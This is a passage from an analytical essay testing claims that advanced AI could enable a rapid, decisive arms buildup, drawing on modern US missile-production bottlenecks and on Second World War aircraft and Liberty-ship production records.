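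If AI did all the research and administration for free, these companies' costs would fall by a factor of about two to three. For a tenfold reduction, they would also have to cut their production costs by roughly two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale thinks purchased parts could become much cheaper for the same reasons as the finished product. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, though its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference comes from development and testing. Military products also cost more because they require extra paperwork and staff with security clearances.

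But star trackers are expensive partly because manufacturers make so few of them. A country ordering tens of thousands would spread the development cost over many more units, making each one cheaper even without AI. AI engineering would then save less per unit, because materials, machinery and assembly would make up more of the price. Pimpale's argument is therefore strongest for complex equipment made in small numbers, and weaker for the very large fleets that a disarming capability might require.

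Lower costs also do not necessarily speed up a buildup, since money alone did not get the US Army's new plant in Texas to produce usable shell bodies. Cheaper engineering can save time if design work is holding up production, but it does little to relieve a shortage of machine tools.

Pimpale's earlier and longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a country could gain a disarming capability two to five years after achieving a large enough lead in AI. It suggests that a superpower could afford about 100,000 interceptors in orbit within a normal defence budget. Building them in five years would require an average of 20,000 a year, and building them in two would require 50,000. Peak output would have to be higher than these averages because manufacturers would need time to increase production.

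Pimpale also recognizes that the speed at which people can run experiments would limit how much AI could accelerate development, however capable it became. This is an example of Amdahl's Law, which states that if a share s of a project's time cannot be shortened, the project can go at most 1/s times faster. A six-year programme with two years of unavoidable testing would still take two years if AI did everything else instantly.

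### The claim of a decisive military advantage

Aschenbrenner made a more sweeping prediction in 2024 in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. AI would automate AI research, soon become superintelligent, and then do a century's worth of research in other fields within years. Robots would take over factories, and the economy could grow by 30 percent a year or more, possibly doubling several times a year. The result would be "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage". *The Free World Must Prevail*, another part of the series, makes the same claim about economic and military power together.

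The range of growth rates is too wide to show how fast a country could arm. Growth of 30 percent a year means an annual multiplier of 1.3, lower than any in the wartime tables, while two doublings a year would mean a multiplier of 4. But Aschenbrenner expects competition between states to lead governments to remove regulatory barriers to military production sooner than barriers elsewhere.

Much of the predicted advantage comes from new kinds of weapons, which might make the number of weapons less important. But engineers would still have to test the new weapons, and factories would have to make them. Physical testing is slow, and people would have to build the first robots before robots could build more. Partly for these reasons, Aschenbrenner expects robotics to cause some delay, though at most a few years. That is short compared with the century of research he expects AI to compress, but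 long enough to matter to a rival trying to respond.

It is also uncertain how large a lead would be decisive. Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why an economy twice the size of a rival's might have a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance.

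Even a twofold lead could take years to appear. Suppose two countries of equal size follow the growth path described above, with energy output doubling after 4.3 years, again after 2.3 more, and every 20 months from then on. If one starts two years before the other, its energy output will reach twice its rival's about seven years after it starts.

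## The view that modern states could not match wartime rates

Many defence industry analysts doubt that a modern state could produce arms as fast as governments did in the 1940s, which is the minimum that both earlier views assume. They point out that weapons makers now depend on very few suppliers, keep little spare capacity and need years to deliver a new order. Most of their evidence concerns guided missiles, which the United States has been trying to produce faster since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

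### Few suppliers and little spare capacity

Missile manufacturers buy many of their parts from other companies, and often only one company makes a given part. *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) cites a government report on 35 important munitions, which found that 98 percent of the critical components two or three steps down the supply chain had a single source. When one of those suppliers can't deliver, every production line that needs its part stops.

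Solid rocket motors are a common bottleneck. Northrop Grumman and L3Harris still dominate the American industry, according to CSIS. Rocket motors have no large civilian market, so capacity follows military orders, which have risen and fallen sharply. Few companies will pay to keep machines and skilled workers idle when orders are low. Many of the smaller suppliers disappeared over the past two decades, according to the summary of a podcast by Andersen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America's Munitions Ramp*.

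Electronics cause a different problem, because chipmakers often stop producing a chip decades before the missile that uses it leaves service. The missile's manufacturer must either buy a lifetime supply before production ends or redesign the part and test it again, which takes time that a government doesn't have in a crisis.

The American arms industry was slow to increase production even before it shrank at the end of the Cold War. In 1982 the Department of Defense tested its mobilization plans in an exercise called Proud Saber 83 and concluded that a six-month surge "would yield only a negligible increase in production". The reasons were long lead times for parts, a shortage of specialized equipment, and reliance on sole-source subcontractors for the components that limited the rate of production.

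The result is an estimate from a planning exercise, not a measurement of factory output. Six months is also a short test. American industry needed 12 to 18 months to reach quantity production of artillery in the First World War, so a planner then might have reached the same conclusion about the first six months.

### Four missiles sent to Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provided a better test. In 2024 the Department of Defense published a list of munitions whose output had risen since the invasion, alongside the $5.3 billion it had invested in expanding production. Loidolt tested whether the spending had caused the increases. The list left out weapons whose output had stagnated, so he compared four missiles with very different production results. The United States had sent all four to Ukraine, and officials or manufacturers had wanted to speed up production of each. The US Army manages all four,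 so differences between the armed services cannot explain the results.

The last column below is calculated from Loidolt's percentages.

| Missile | In service since | Orders before the invasion | Change in output, 2022–2024 | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger (shoulder-fired, anti-aircraft) | 1981 | No American orders for 18 years | New missiles due in mid-2026 at the earliest | none |
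| Javelin (shoulder-fired, anti-tank) | 1996 | Barely enough to keep the line open | Up 14 percent | 1.07 |
| GMLRS (guided artillery rocket) | 2005 | More than 26,000 in 2017–2021 | Up 40 percent | 1.18 |
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | 2015 | More than 1,000 in 2015–2021 | Up more than 100 percent | at least 1.41 |

Money arrived quickly in every case. The Army ordered replacement Stingers within 20 days of receiving funds in May 2022. But some components of the missile's seeker, which guides it to the target, were no longer sold, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble it by hand had retired. Javelin's manufacturer hoped to double output, but shortages of rocket motors, labour and test equipment held it back.

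The two missiles with large recent orders were in a much better position. Before the invasion, the manufacturer of GMLRS had bought a lifetime supply of critical chips and begun to set up a second source of rocket motors. The manufacturer of PAC-3 MSE had started expanding its factory in 2019 and already planned to make 500 interceptors a year. It finished the expansion by late 2022, and output reached 550 a year sooner than expected. Loidolt concludes that orders and investments from before the crisis, rather than spending during it, explain the surges.

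Complexity does not explain the pattern, because PAC-3 MSE is more advanced than Javelin, yet its output grew much faster. Age might, because the newer the missile, the more its output rose. A newer design has fewer obsolete parts and more of its original workforce, regardless of what the Army ordered. It is hard to separate the effect of age from that of the Army's orders with only four missiles, which Loidolt acknowledges are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable.

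The period is also too short to show that crisis spending fails. If a new order or factory takes three years to produce missiles, money from 2022 could not have had much effect by 2024. Loidolt acknowledges that the spending may pay off later. His results better support the claim that a surge starts slowly than the claim that it must stay small.

### Rebuilding stocks after the Iran war

The United States fired large numbers of missiles in a 39-day campaign against Iran in 2026. That May, *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, a CSIS paper by Mark Cancian and Chris Park, estimated when stocks of seven munitions would return to prewar levels.

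| Munition | Back to prewar stock | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | Late 2030 | Over 1,000 fired; past orders averaged 86 a year |
| THAAD interceptor | End of 2029 | Heavy use; production limited to 96 a year |
| Patriot interceptor | 2029 or later | Past orders averaged 225 a year; half of output goes abroad |
| SM-3 naval interceptor | Early 2029 | Small past orders, but relatively light use |
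| SM-6 naval interceptor | Early 2029 | Small past orders, but relatively light use |
| JASSM cruise missile | Within about a year | Over 1,100 fired; past orders averaged nearly 500 a year |
| Precision Strike Missile | Within months | Small prewar stock and limited use |

Stocks of these missiles are secret, so the dates rest on public budget documents and estimates of how many the forces fired.

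Much of the delay comes from procurement lead time, the period between Congress providing money and the missiles arriving. Cancian and Park divide it into three parts, using the JASSMs in the 2027 budget as an example:

- **Administrative lead time** runs from the appropriation to a signed contract and takes 6 months.
- **Production lead time** runs from the contract to the first delivery and takes 36 months.
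- **Full lot production time** runs from the first delivery to the last and takes 11 months.

The total is 53 months. If the money became available in October 2026, when the 2027 fiscal year began, the last missile would arrive in early 2031.

Some of the 36-month production lead time is spent waiting in a queue rather than building the missile. The wait grows when a company has more orders than it can handle, or when it fits deliveries to other countries between those to the United States. Some of the lead time is also needed for suppliers to make parts, including slow steps such as curing rocket propellant. A government could shorten the queue by putting its own orders first, but that would not speed up the physical work.

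JASSM and Tomahawk missiles show that lead time alone is a poor guide to output. American forces fired more than 1,000 of each, and their production lead times are similar, at 36 and 34 months. Yet the JASSM stock should recover within about a year, while the Tomahawk stock will take until late 2030. The Air Force had been ordering JASSMs in large numbers for a decade, so hundreds were already due for delivery. This supports Loidolt's conclusion with a different pair of weapons. It also means that a long lead time delays the effect of a decision but doesn't limit how many missiles a factory can eventually deliver each year.

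### How fast output is due to grow

In January 2026, Lockheed Martin (2026) announced a seven-year agreement with the government to raise annual capacity for PAC-3 MSE interceptors from about 600 to 2,000. It delivered 620 in 2025, over 60 percent more than two years earlier. The contract, which followed in July, is worth up to $58.6 billion and should triple capacity by the end of 2030, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). For THAAD, which intercepts ballistic missiles, a contract worth up to $35 billion provides for an increase from 96 a year to 400 by 2032, according to American Machinist's *Pentagon Issues $35B to Lockheed for Missiles* (2026).

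These increases are large but slow by wartime standards. Going from 620 PAC-3 MSEs in 2025 to 2,000 in 2030 means multiplying output by about 1.26 each year, and the THAAD increase, starting from 2026, means multiplying it by about 1.27. Both multipliers are below every wartime multiplier in Denain and Rivière's table, including the one for drones. At the rate for American fighters (2.8), PAC-3 MSE output would pass 2,000 a year after about 14 months.

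At a multiplier of 1.26, a country would need about 11 years to build a stock equal to 50 years of its starting output, compared with 3.8 years at the fighter rate. The 100,000 orbital interceptors in Pimpale's essay would take 50 years to build at 2,000 a year. Interceptors would be a different product with their own factories, but the comparison shows roughly how far current missile production is from the scale a disarming capability might require.

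Even the planned growth may not happen. In August, CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* noted that 92 percent of the 3,203 PAC-3 MSEs in the 2027 budget request depended on a spending bill that Congress might not pass.

Suppliers also have to expand, and their contracts came later. According to Giangreco (2026), in *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, L3Harris announced a $4.7 billion order for the interceptor's propulsion in September and expects two new plants in Arkansas to be operating by 2027. In October, nine months after the original agreement, Singsit (2026) reported Boeing's $14.7 billion contract to triple output of the seekers, in *Boeing nets $14.7bn contract to triple PAC-3 MSE seeker output*.

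The two CSIS analyses disagree about whether building 2,000 PAC-3 MSEs a year requires new capacity. Cancian and Park treat it as a rate that existing tools and buildings could reach with more shifts. The August analysis treats it as new capacity that the industry will take until 2030 to add. Both could be right if the final assembly plant has spare capacity but the makers of motors and seekers do not. In that case, money for the assembly plant would achieve little until those suppliers expanded.

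Contracts continued through the autumn. Stone (2026) reported one of the largest on October 1 in *US Navy awards RTX's Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*. Missile stocks had not recovered by then. In November, CSIS warned in a new report that the Iran war had strained them (Fletcher, 2026, *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows*).

### What states chose and what they could do

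The United States paid for extra missiles without mobilizing its economy, and its carmakers went on making cars, so the missile record is weak evidence of what the country could do in a total war. Defence spending was 3.1 percent of GDP in 2025, according to CSIS, compared with Harrison's figure of 43 percent for the Second World War.

The US government also paid late. The agreement to triple PAC-3 MSE capacity came almost four years after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Lockheed Martin (2025) says it had already started raising output with its own money. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, noted that Congress had not passed a defence budget on time for seven years. Companies have little reason to build a second factory if they expect orders to stop, and Pentagon officials have acknowledged that their habitual short-term contracts helped cause the shortfall, according to the Washington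 Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*.

Rebuilding times also make production look slower than it is, because the United States shares the output with its allies. Seventeen other countries besides Ukraine use the Patriot interceptor. Sending them half of each year's production slows the recovery of American stocks without reducing the production rate. In a total war the government could keep everything its factories made. It has already begun to keep a larger share, and Poland expects delays to its Patriot interceptors, as Sprenger (2026) notes in *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*.

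Some signs suggest that industry can move faster when it is free to use other factories or simpler designs. GM Defense, a subsidiary of General Motors, delivered its first components for the PAC-3 MSE missile in less than a month, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). This is a small modern example of a car company moving into weapons. The Pentagon also signed agreements in May 2026 for 10,000 cheap ground-launched cruise missiles. Anduril, one of the manufacturers, is due to deliver its first 1,000 in 2027, according to CSIS, while a new order of Tomahawks takes 34 months to produce its first missile. Anduril's deliveries are only promised so far, and the cheap missiles cannot do everything a Tomahawk can.

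Choice does not explain everything, however, because industry sometimes could not deliver what the government had decided to buy. The Army paid for Stingers almost immediately but still faced a wait of about four years. Its new shell plant in Texas had produced no usable shell bodies two years after opening.

Even the Stinger delay resulted from an earlier choice, because the Army had let the production line go idle. Whether that counts as a limit depends on how much warning a government has. A state that suddenly decided to build a disarming capability would have to start with its existing factories and suppliers, whatever the reason they were so few, but one that first spent five years preparing could remove many of these bottlenecks.

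Production of the PAC-3 MSE should help show whether low output reflects unwillingness or inability to produce more. If Congress funds the whole programme and output reaches 2,000 a year by 2030, small orders were probably the main limit before. If the money arrives and output still falls well short, the limits lie in industry. A shortfall caused by missing appropriations would be little evidence of what factories can do.

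A paid trial would give an answer sooner. Loidolt recommends paying companies to take part in surge exercises. The government could go further and pay one missile line and all its suppliers to run at their maximum rate for a year, recording which part ran out first and how long the shortage took to fix. It could also publish how much of each production lead time is work and how much is waiting. If most of the 36-month lead time for a JASSM turned out to be waiting, the government could save much of that time by putting its own orders first, without any new technology.

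Rocket motors offer a narrower test. According to CSIS, Anduril opened a plant in Mississippi in 2025 and expected to be able to make up to 6,000 motors a year by the end of 2026. If the plant reaches that rate and missile output rises soon afterwards, years of motor shortages will seem to have come from too little investment. If missile output stays flat despite the new motors, some other part is limiting production, and adding one supplier at a time will be a slow way to expand.

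Data from Russia and Ukraine would also help test this view, because both countries devote a larger share of GDP to defence than the United States does and so have gone further towards mobilization. A fair comparison would use missiles of similar complexity and allow for sanctions, air attacks and imported parts. If Russian or Ukrainian output of such missiles also grew by only about a quarter each year despite ample orders, it would be harder to blame the slow American increase on a lack of political will.

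## American aircraft production, 1938–1945

The United States built almost 300,000 military aircraft between July 1940 and August 1945, in the best-known arms surge of the Second World War. Factories reported monthly on the work, so the records show in some detail what limited output at each stage.

### How fast output grew

The industry was small before the war. In 1937 American companies built about 3,100 aircraft, mostly small private planes, and in 1939 military output was about 2,000. The Army Air Forces' statistics in *Aircraft and Equipment* count military planes accepted from factories starting in 1940. In the table, the multipliers (m) for 1945 use annual rates.

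| Year | All military aircraft | m | Fighters | m | Heavy bombers | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | about 3.0 | 1,689 | – | 61 | – |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 | 4,421 | 2.6 | 318 | 5.2 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 | 10,780 | 2.4 | 2,615 | 8.2 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 | 24,005 | 2.2 | 9,524 | 3.6 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 | 38,895 | 1.6 | 15,173 | 1.6 |
| 1945 (to August) | 45,377 | 0.7 | 20,764 | 0.8 | 4,199 | 0.4 |

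Counting planes understates the growth in production, because the planes became larger. Trainers fell from 45 percent of the total in 1940 to 8 percent in 1944. A common alternative is airframe weight, the weight of the aircraft's structure without its engines. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, gives this and two other measures for 1940 and 1944.

| Measure | 1940 | 1944 | Increase | Average m |
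|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of military aircraft | 6,028 | 95,272 | 16-fold | 2.0 |
| Engine horsepower | 16 million | 431 million | 27-fold | 2.3 |
| Value | $552 million | $16.7 billion | 30-fold | 2.3 |
| Airframe weight | 24.6 million lb | 1,101 million lb | 45-fold | 2.6 |

The measured growth rate depends even more on the years chosen than on the unit. The number of aircraft produced grew by an average factor of 2.9 a year from 1939 to 1942, but only 1.4 a year from 1942 to 1944.

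Denain and Rivière use a fighter multiplier of 2.8, but in the official figures, fighter output did not grow that fast in any calendar year after 1940, and its average multiplier from 1940 to 1944 was 2.2. They may have used different years or a different count. At 2.2, a country would need about 4.7 years to build a stock equal to 50 years of its starting output, compared with 3.8 years at 2.8.

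### From foreign orders to converted car plants

The expansion began with British and French money. In 1938 Britain ordered up to 250 Hudson bombers from Lockheed for $25 million, the largest order an American aircraft manufacturer had ever received. French engine orders rescued Pratt & Whitney, which was close to bankruptcy. By 1940 Britain and France had ordered more than 6,000 planes and invested $72 million in American aircraft factories. By one estimate, that investment brought the later expansion forward by a year.

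On May 16, 1940, Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. A hundred days later, the government had ordered 343. Companies were reluctant to sign contracts while Congress debated the limits on their profits and how quickly they could write off the cost of new factories. Congress eventually relaxed both rules, but the companies still could not afford to expand on the scale required. The government therefore paid for most of the new plants and let the companies run them.

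Builders put up some factories in as little as 30 days, but equipping and staffing them took longer. Machine tools were scarce early in the expansion, then materials, then workers. Managers were also scarce. The average workforce of the five leading airframe companies grew from 3,500 at the end of 1938 to more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. *The Production Record* quotes a study that called the time needed to build up management "one of the principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion".

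Engine production had to grow as well, from fewer than 16,000 military engines in 1940 to about 257,000 in 1944. Car companies and their suppliers eventually made more than half of the engines built during the war, but converting to this work was difficult. When Ford prepared to make Pratt & Whitney engines, it already had only a tenth of the tools it needed. Many smaller firms also preferred to keep supplying car manufacturers until the government cut civilian car production.

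Monthly output first matched Roosevelt's target in August 1942, when the armed forces accepted 4,276 planes. That was 27 months after his speech. By then he had set higher targets, 60,000 planes for 1942 and 125,000 for 1943, and the industry missed both.

### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, was the most ambitious attempt to build aircraft the way cars were built. The company broke ground in the spring of 1941 and planned a complete assembly line for the B-24, a four-engine bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. A Ford executive who had visited Consolidated's factory in San Diego described a plane "put together as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes".

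Drawings existed for only about 80 percent of the B-24, and many of them contradicted each other. Ford's new workers could not fill the gaps as experienced mechanics could, so Ford replaced the original 7,500 drawings with more than 20,000 simpler ones. As many as half of its workers quit in a single month. Ford's plant had delivered 24 bombers by the end of 1942, and at one point the government considered taking it over.

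Willow Run's output then rose to 1,291 bombers in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. The plant averaged 333 a month in 1944 and accounted for more than two-fifths of all B-24s built that year. But by the time it reached this rate, the Army wanted the larger, longer-range B-29 instead.

Ford's mass-production methods gave Willow Run a much higher eventual rate of output than Consolidated's own new plant in Fort Worth, Texas, but did not get production going much sooner. Fort Worth delivered 9 B-24s in 1942, 1,123 in 1943 and 1,611 in 1944.

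Assembly lines also work best when the design stays the same, but aircraft designs kept changing. Crews in combat needed more armour, guns, fuel or radio equipment, and their needs differed between the desert and the Arctic. Manufacturers asked the government to freeze its designs, but unchanged planes would soon have been inferior to the enemy's.

The compromise was to keep the factory model fairly standard and alter finished planes elsewhere. The first modification centre opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. Aircraft companies were too busy to run all the centres, so the Army Air Forces turned to the airlines, which had suitable maintenance shops. At their peak the centres employed more than 45,000 people, and depots overseas made further modifications. In one extreme case, workers spent 8,000 hours modifying a plane that had taken 9,000 hours to build.

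Factories therefore produced more planes than were ready for combat. The Army Air Forces started moving more of the changes back into the factories only in the summer of 1944, when production was high enough to risk some delay.

### The learning curve

Factories also got better at building each plane. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production, proposed that the cost of building a given model at a given plant falls in a regular way as the plant builds more of them. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, describe the relation as a power function. If C(n) is the cost of the nth plane, or the hours of labour it takes, then

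C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Each time the total number of planes built doubles, the labor hours needed for each plane fall by the same percentage. On an 80 percent curve, they fall to 80 percent of their previous level, which makes the exponent b about 0.32. If the first plane takes 100,000 hours, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the thousandth about 10,800. The next doubling requires another thousand planes and reduces the hours per plane by only about 2,200.

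Learning of this kind cannot by itself produce a wartime surge. If a new factory on an 80 percent curve kept the same number of workers, its monthly output would rise by about 39 percent during its second year and 21 percent during its third. Aircraft production grew much faster because the industry also hired more workers. *The Production Record* estimates that the industry's workforce grew perhaps 16-fold between 1940 and 1944. Since the total weight of airframes produced grew 45-fold, output per worker rose about 2.8-fold.

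The chapter nevertheless credits new production techniques more than any other factor. The number of workers matters more in the arithmetic, but the two are hard to separate because assembly lines divided the work into simple tasks, which allowed companies to use people they could not have trained as skilled mechanics in time.

Wright's relation can be checked against the hours that four plants reported. Each prediction below starts from a plant's January 1943 figure and follows an 80 percent curve as the number of planes the plant had built since 1940 increases.

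| Plane and plant | Built by end of 1942 | Built by end of 1943 | Hours, Jan. 1943 | Predicted hours, Jan. 1944 | Actual hours, Jan. 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber, Seattle | 1,456 | 3,796 | 35,400 | 26,000 | 18,600 |
| B-24 bomber, San Diego | 1,299 | 3,644 | 24,800 | 17,800 | 14,500 |
| P-47 fighter, Farmingdale | 517 | 3,543 | 22,200 | 11,900 | 9,100 |
| C-46 transport, Buffalo | 46 | 399 | 113,000 | 56,400 | 49,500 |

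At all four plants, labor hours fell faster than an 80 percent learning curve predicted. Either the plants gained more from each doubling of cumulative output than the curve assumes, or something besides their own experience was making them more productive.

### Experience or the passage of time

These explanations are usually hard to tell apart. When output grows steadily, experience builds up as time passes, so a fall in cost could be due to either. Cheaper products also attract more buyers, so falling costs can cause high production as well as result from it.

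The war partly removed both problems. Military need drove demand more than price did, and production of many weapons rose sharply and then fell. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at about 400 in September 1943 and had dropped steeply by the following spring, yet the hours needed per vehicle kept falling. This suggests that the hours needed depended more on the total number built than on the current rate of production.

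Lafond and colleagues collected 152 monthly series on labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with data on changes in unit cost for more than 500 military products. They also used official indices of contract prices. Their main result is that experience and a general time trend contributed about equally to the fall in costs.

For an 80 percent curve, an equal split would mean that doubling the number built lowers the cost by only about 11 percent if no time passes. The rest of the 20 percent would come from improvements that happen anyway, such as methods learned from other industries. This is an average, and the effect of experience on cost ranged from steep declines for some products to almost none for others.

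The time trend may also include effects of the war programme. If factories learned from one another's production, for example, a larger programme could have sped up improvement at all of them. Lafond and colleagues' data do not identify the mechanisms behind either half of the improvement, so they do not rule out that a government could have sped up the half attributed to the time trend.

### How larger orders raised productivity

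Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, finds that larger orders made aircraft plants more productive, especially plants that were already short of capacity.

The data come from monthly reports that manufacturers had to file with the Army Air Forces. In a 2023 draft of the study, Ilzetzki describes records from 61 plants that made 83 aircraft models, in 204 plant-model combinations. The reports list the hours of labour that went into the last plane delivered each month, the floor space in use and the number of people on each shift. These figures can be used to estimate total factor productivity, the output a plant gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

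The government gave more orders to plants it expected to perform well, so comparing busy plants with quiet ones would be misleading. Ilzetzki avoids this problem by using changes in military strategy. In August 1943, for example, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers in a raid on Schweinfurt in Germany. The losses strengthened the case for long-range fighter escorts, so a fighter plant could receive more orders for reasons unrelated to its efficiency.

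To capture such shifts, Ilzetzki divides aircraft into six broad types and predicts demand at each plant from the output of the same type at all other plants. He then compares how productivity changed on production lines whose predicted demand rose by different amounts. The method would fail if productivity determined the choice between, say, fighters and bombers, but wartime documents suggest that the choice mostly followed military needs.

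In the published version, a 1 percent increase in demand raised total factor productivity by about 0.5 percent after 12 months, according to Ilzetzki's appendix. The estimate in the 2023 draft was about a third of a percent. Alternative versions of the published estimate range from 0.38 to 0.55 percent. A simple regression that does not use the shifts in strategy shows almost no effect, so the result depends heavily on the method.

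For each 1 percent of extra demand, plants that had used their buildings and machines relatively little at the start of the war gained about 0.27 percent, while those that had used them more gained about 0.50 percent. The gap persists in most of the appendix's checks, but it cannot be statistically distinguished from zero when plant use is measured a year earlier.

Ilzetzki's explanation is that a plant close to its limits has more to gain from a better method. Producing more with the old method means paying overtime, typically at a 50 percent premium, and wearing out machines faster. These costs rise increasingly steeply as the plant gets busier. Once they exceed the one-off cost of reorganizing the work, the plant changes its methods. A plant with spare capacity can meet the same increase by using that capacity.

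Boeing's Seattle plant fits this explanation. In early 1942 its workers averaged 50 hours a week, and from then on the plant could barely hire fast enough to replace those who left. Managers split assembly into many smaller sections so more people could work on each plane without getting in each other's way. They also closed the central parts store and sent parts directly to where workers needed them. Labour productivity rose by 240 percent between Pearl Harbor and the end of the war, even though many skilled workers had left for the armed forces or moved up to supervisory jobs.

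Plants may have appeared more productive only because they were leaving work to the modification centres. Ilzetzki checked this for the few centres that served a single plant and found almost no relation between a plant's productivity growth and the centre's employment.

### Whether output could have risen faster

Employment figures support the view that the industry could have built more planes in 1944. Employment peaked at about 2.1 million in late 1943, before monthly output peaked at 9,086 planes in March 1944. Employment had fallen 14 percent by August, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) reports that rising productivity allowed companies to meet their schedules. The low multiplier for 1944 is therefore weak evidence of the industry's physical limits.

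Aircraft plants also had unused capacity earlier. According to Ilzetzki's draft, use of buildings and machines in the median plant peaked in late 1942 at 52 percent of round-the-clock operation, or about 87 hours a week at full staffing. Most plants therefore never reached Binder's "emergency use", even in a total war. Running them longer would have required more workers, managers and parts, all of which were scarce.

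Ilzetzki's results suggest that plants with larger orders would have produced somewhat more with the same workers and machines. If a plant's orders rose by 10 percent and stayed at that level, higher productivity might have supplied about half of the increase within a year. But this estimate comes from comparing plants within one industry. If all plants had received more orders at once, they would have competed for the same workers and materials, and the gain might have been smaller.

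Building more aircraft could also have reduced the output of other goods. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* finds that total factor productivity in American manufacturing as a whole fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944, so the productivity gains in aircraft plants were not typical of the wartime economy.

Starting earlier would probably have helped more than ordering more planes in 1942. It would have given factories more experience by any given date and more time to benefit from improvements elsewhere. It would also have brought forward the slow early stages, which larger orders did little to shorten. Most American aircraft of the war took two to three years to go from the start of design to the fifth plane, and nearly all took more than another year to reach the five hundredth. Almost every model the United States built in large numbers was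 already in development by June 1940, a year and a half before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

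## Liberty ships: faster building and its price

Aircraft plants had to keep up with changing designs, but many American shipyards spent most of the war building the same plain cargo ship. They delivered 2,708 Liberty ships, by far the most large seagoing vessels ever built to a single design, according to *Liberty Ships Part 3* (2021) on the naval history website Naval Gazing. *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*, in Invention & Technology, puts the number of yards at 18. The economist Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, counts 2,580 ships from 16 yards, leaving out tankers and other special versions.

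The first ship built at the Bethlehem-Fairfield yard in Baltimore took 244 days from keel laying to delivery. By the last third of 1943, the average for the whole programme was 41 or 42 days.

### How a ship came to take six weeks

The US Maritime Commission, which oversaw merchant shipbuilding, adapted a British design for mass production. Its designers left out all but essential equipment, used fewer different thicknesses of steel, and chose an old-fashioned steam engine that drove the ship at only about 10.5 knots. Because yards built so many ships to the same plans, suppliers could invest in special tooling that would pay for itself only over hundreds of units. The yards could also train workers with no shipbuilding experience to do a few tasks repeatedly.

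Welding replaced most of the riveting. To rivet a hull, workers had to punch, drill and ream thousands of holes and line up the plates very accurately, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Employment, Production, and Conditions of Work in Shipyards*. Welding was faster, and it was easier to teach. Each ship had almost 600,000 feet of welded joints, and welding them took about a third of the direct labour.

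The biggest change was moving most of the work off the slipway, the sloping berth where a hull is built before launch. A yard's output depends on how many slipways it has and how long each ship occupies one. Shops further inland joined steel plates into sections of up to 45 tons, and cranes lifted these onto the hull. About 80 percent of a ship's steel was already in sections before the keel was laid. In mid-1943 each ship at the Oregon yard occupied a slipway for only 17 days. With 11 slipways, that meant about 20 launches a month, compared with five or six if each ship had taken 60 days.

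Building times exaggerate the improvement because they are counted from the day workers laid the keel. A typical ship of 1943 took about 85 days from the first work on its sections, including 35 days of fabrication before the keel was laid. Labour hours are a better measure of efficiency. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the nine yards that had each delivered at least 100 Liberty ships by October 1944, only four of which had reached 200.

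| Ships in order of delivery | Yards | Labour hours per ship | Days from keel to delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9 | 1,067,000 | 205 |
| 41–50 | 9 | 663,000 | 59 |
| 91–100 | 9 | 540,000 | 51 |
| 191–200 | 4 | 396,000 | 32 |
| 291–300 | 4 | 384,000 | 36 |

Between the first and fifth groups of ten ships, building time fell by 71 percent, but the labour needed per ship fell by only 38 percent. Much of the time was therefore saved by having more people work on each ship at once and by starting the work earlier. Across 16 yards and 2,404 ships, the average ship took 604,000 hours of labour and 62 days to build.

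The most famous Liberty ship was built much faster than the yards could sustain. In November 1942, workers at the Richmond No. 2 yard in California launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days and 15 hours after laying its keel, and finished it three days later. They had prefabricated much more of the ship than usual, and the yard put exceptional resources into it. Thompson calls the effort a publicity stunt and notes that the yard's next fastest ship took 25 days. At the *Peary*'s pace, the yard's 12 slipways would have launched about 940 ships a year, but the yard delivered 351 Liberty ships in the entire war.

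### How long the yards took

Setting up the yards and bringing them to full output took far longer than building a ship. Most of the dates below come from Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 2* (2021), and the tonnages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Tonnages are in deadweight tons, which measure how much a ship can carry.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 1940 | A British mission arrives to order 60 freighters |
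| December 1940 | Contractors agree to build them at two new yards |
| January 1941 | Roosevelt announces 200 more ships, from seven new yards with 51 slipways |
| September 1941 | The first Liberty ship enters the water |
| February 1942 | Roosevelt raises the targets to 9 million tons for 1942 and 15 million for 1943 |
| May 1942 | Building time averages 151 days |
| June 1942 | Building time averages 118 days |
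| July 1942 | The Commission cancels a large new yard because steel is short |
| May 1943 | Monthly deliveries reach 1.8 million tons, then level off |
| Late 1943 | Building time averages 41 or 42 days |

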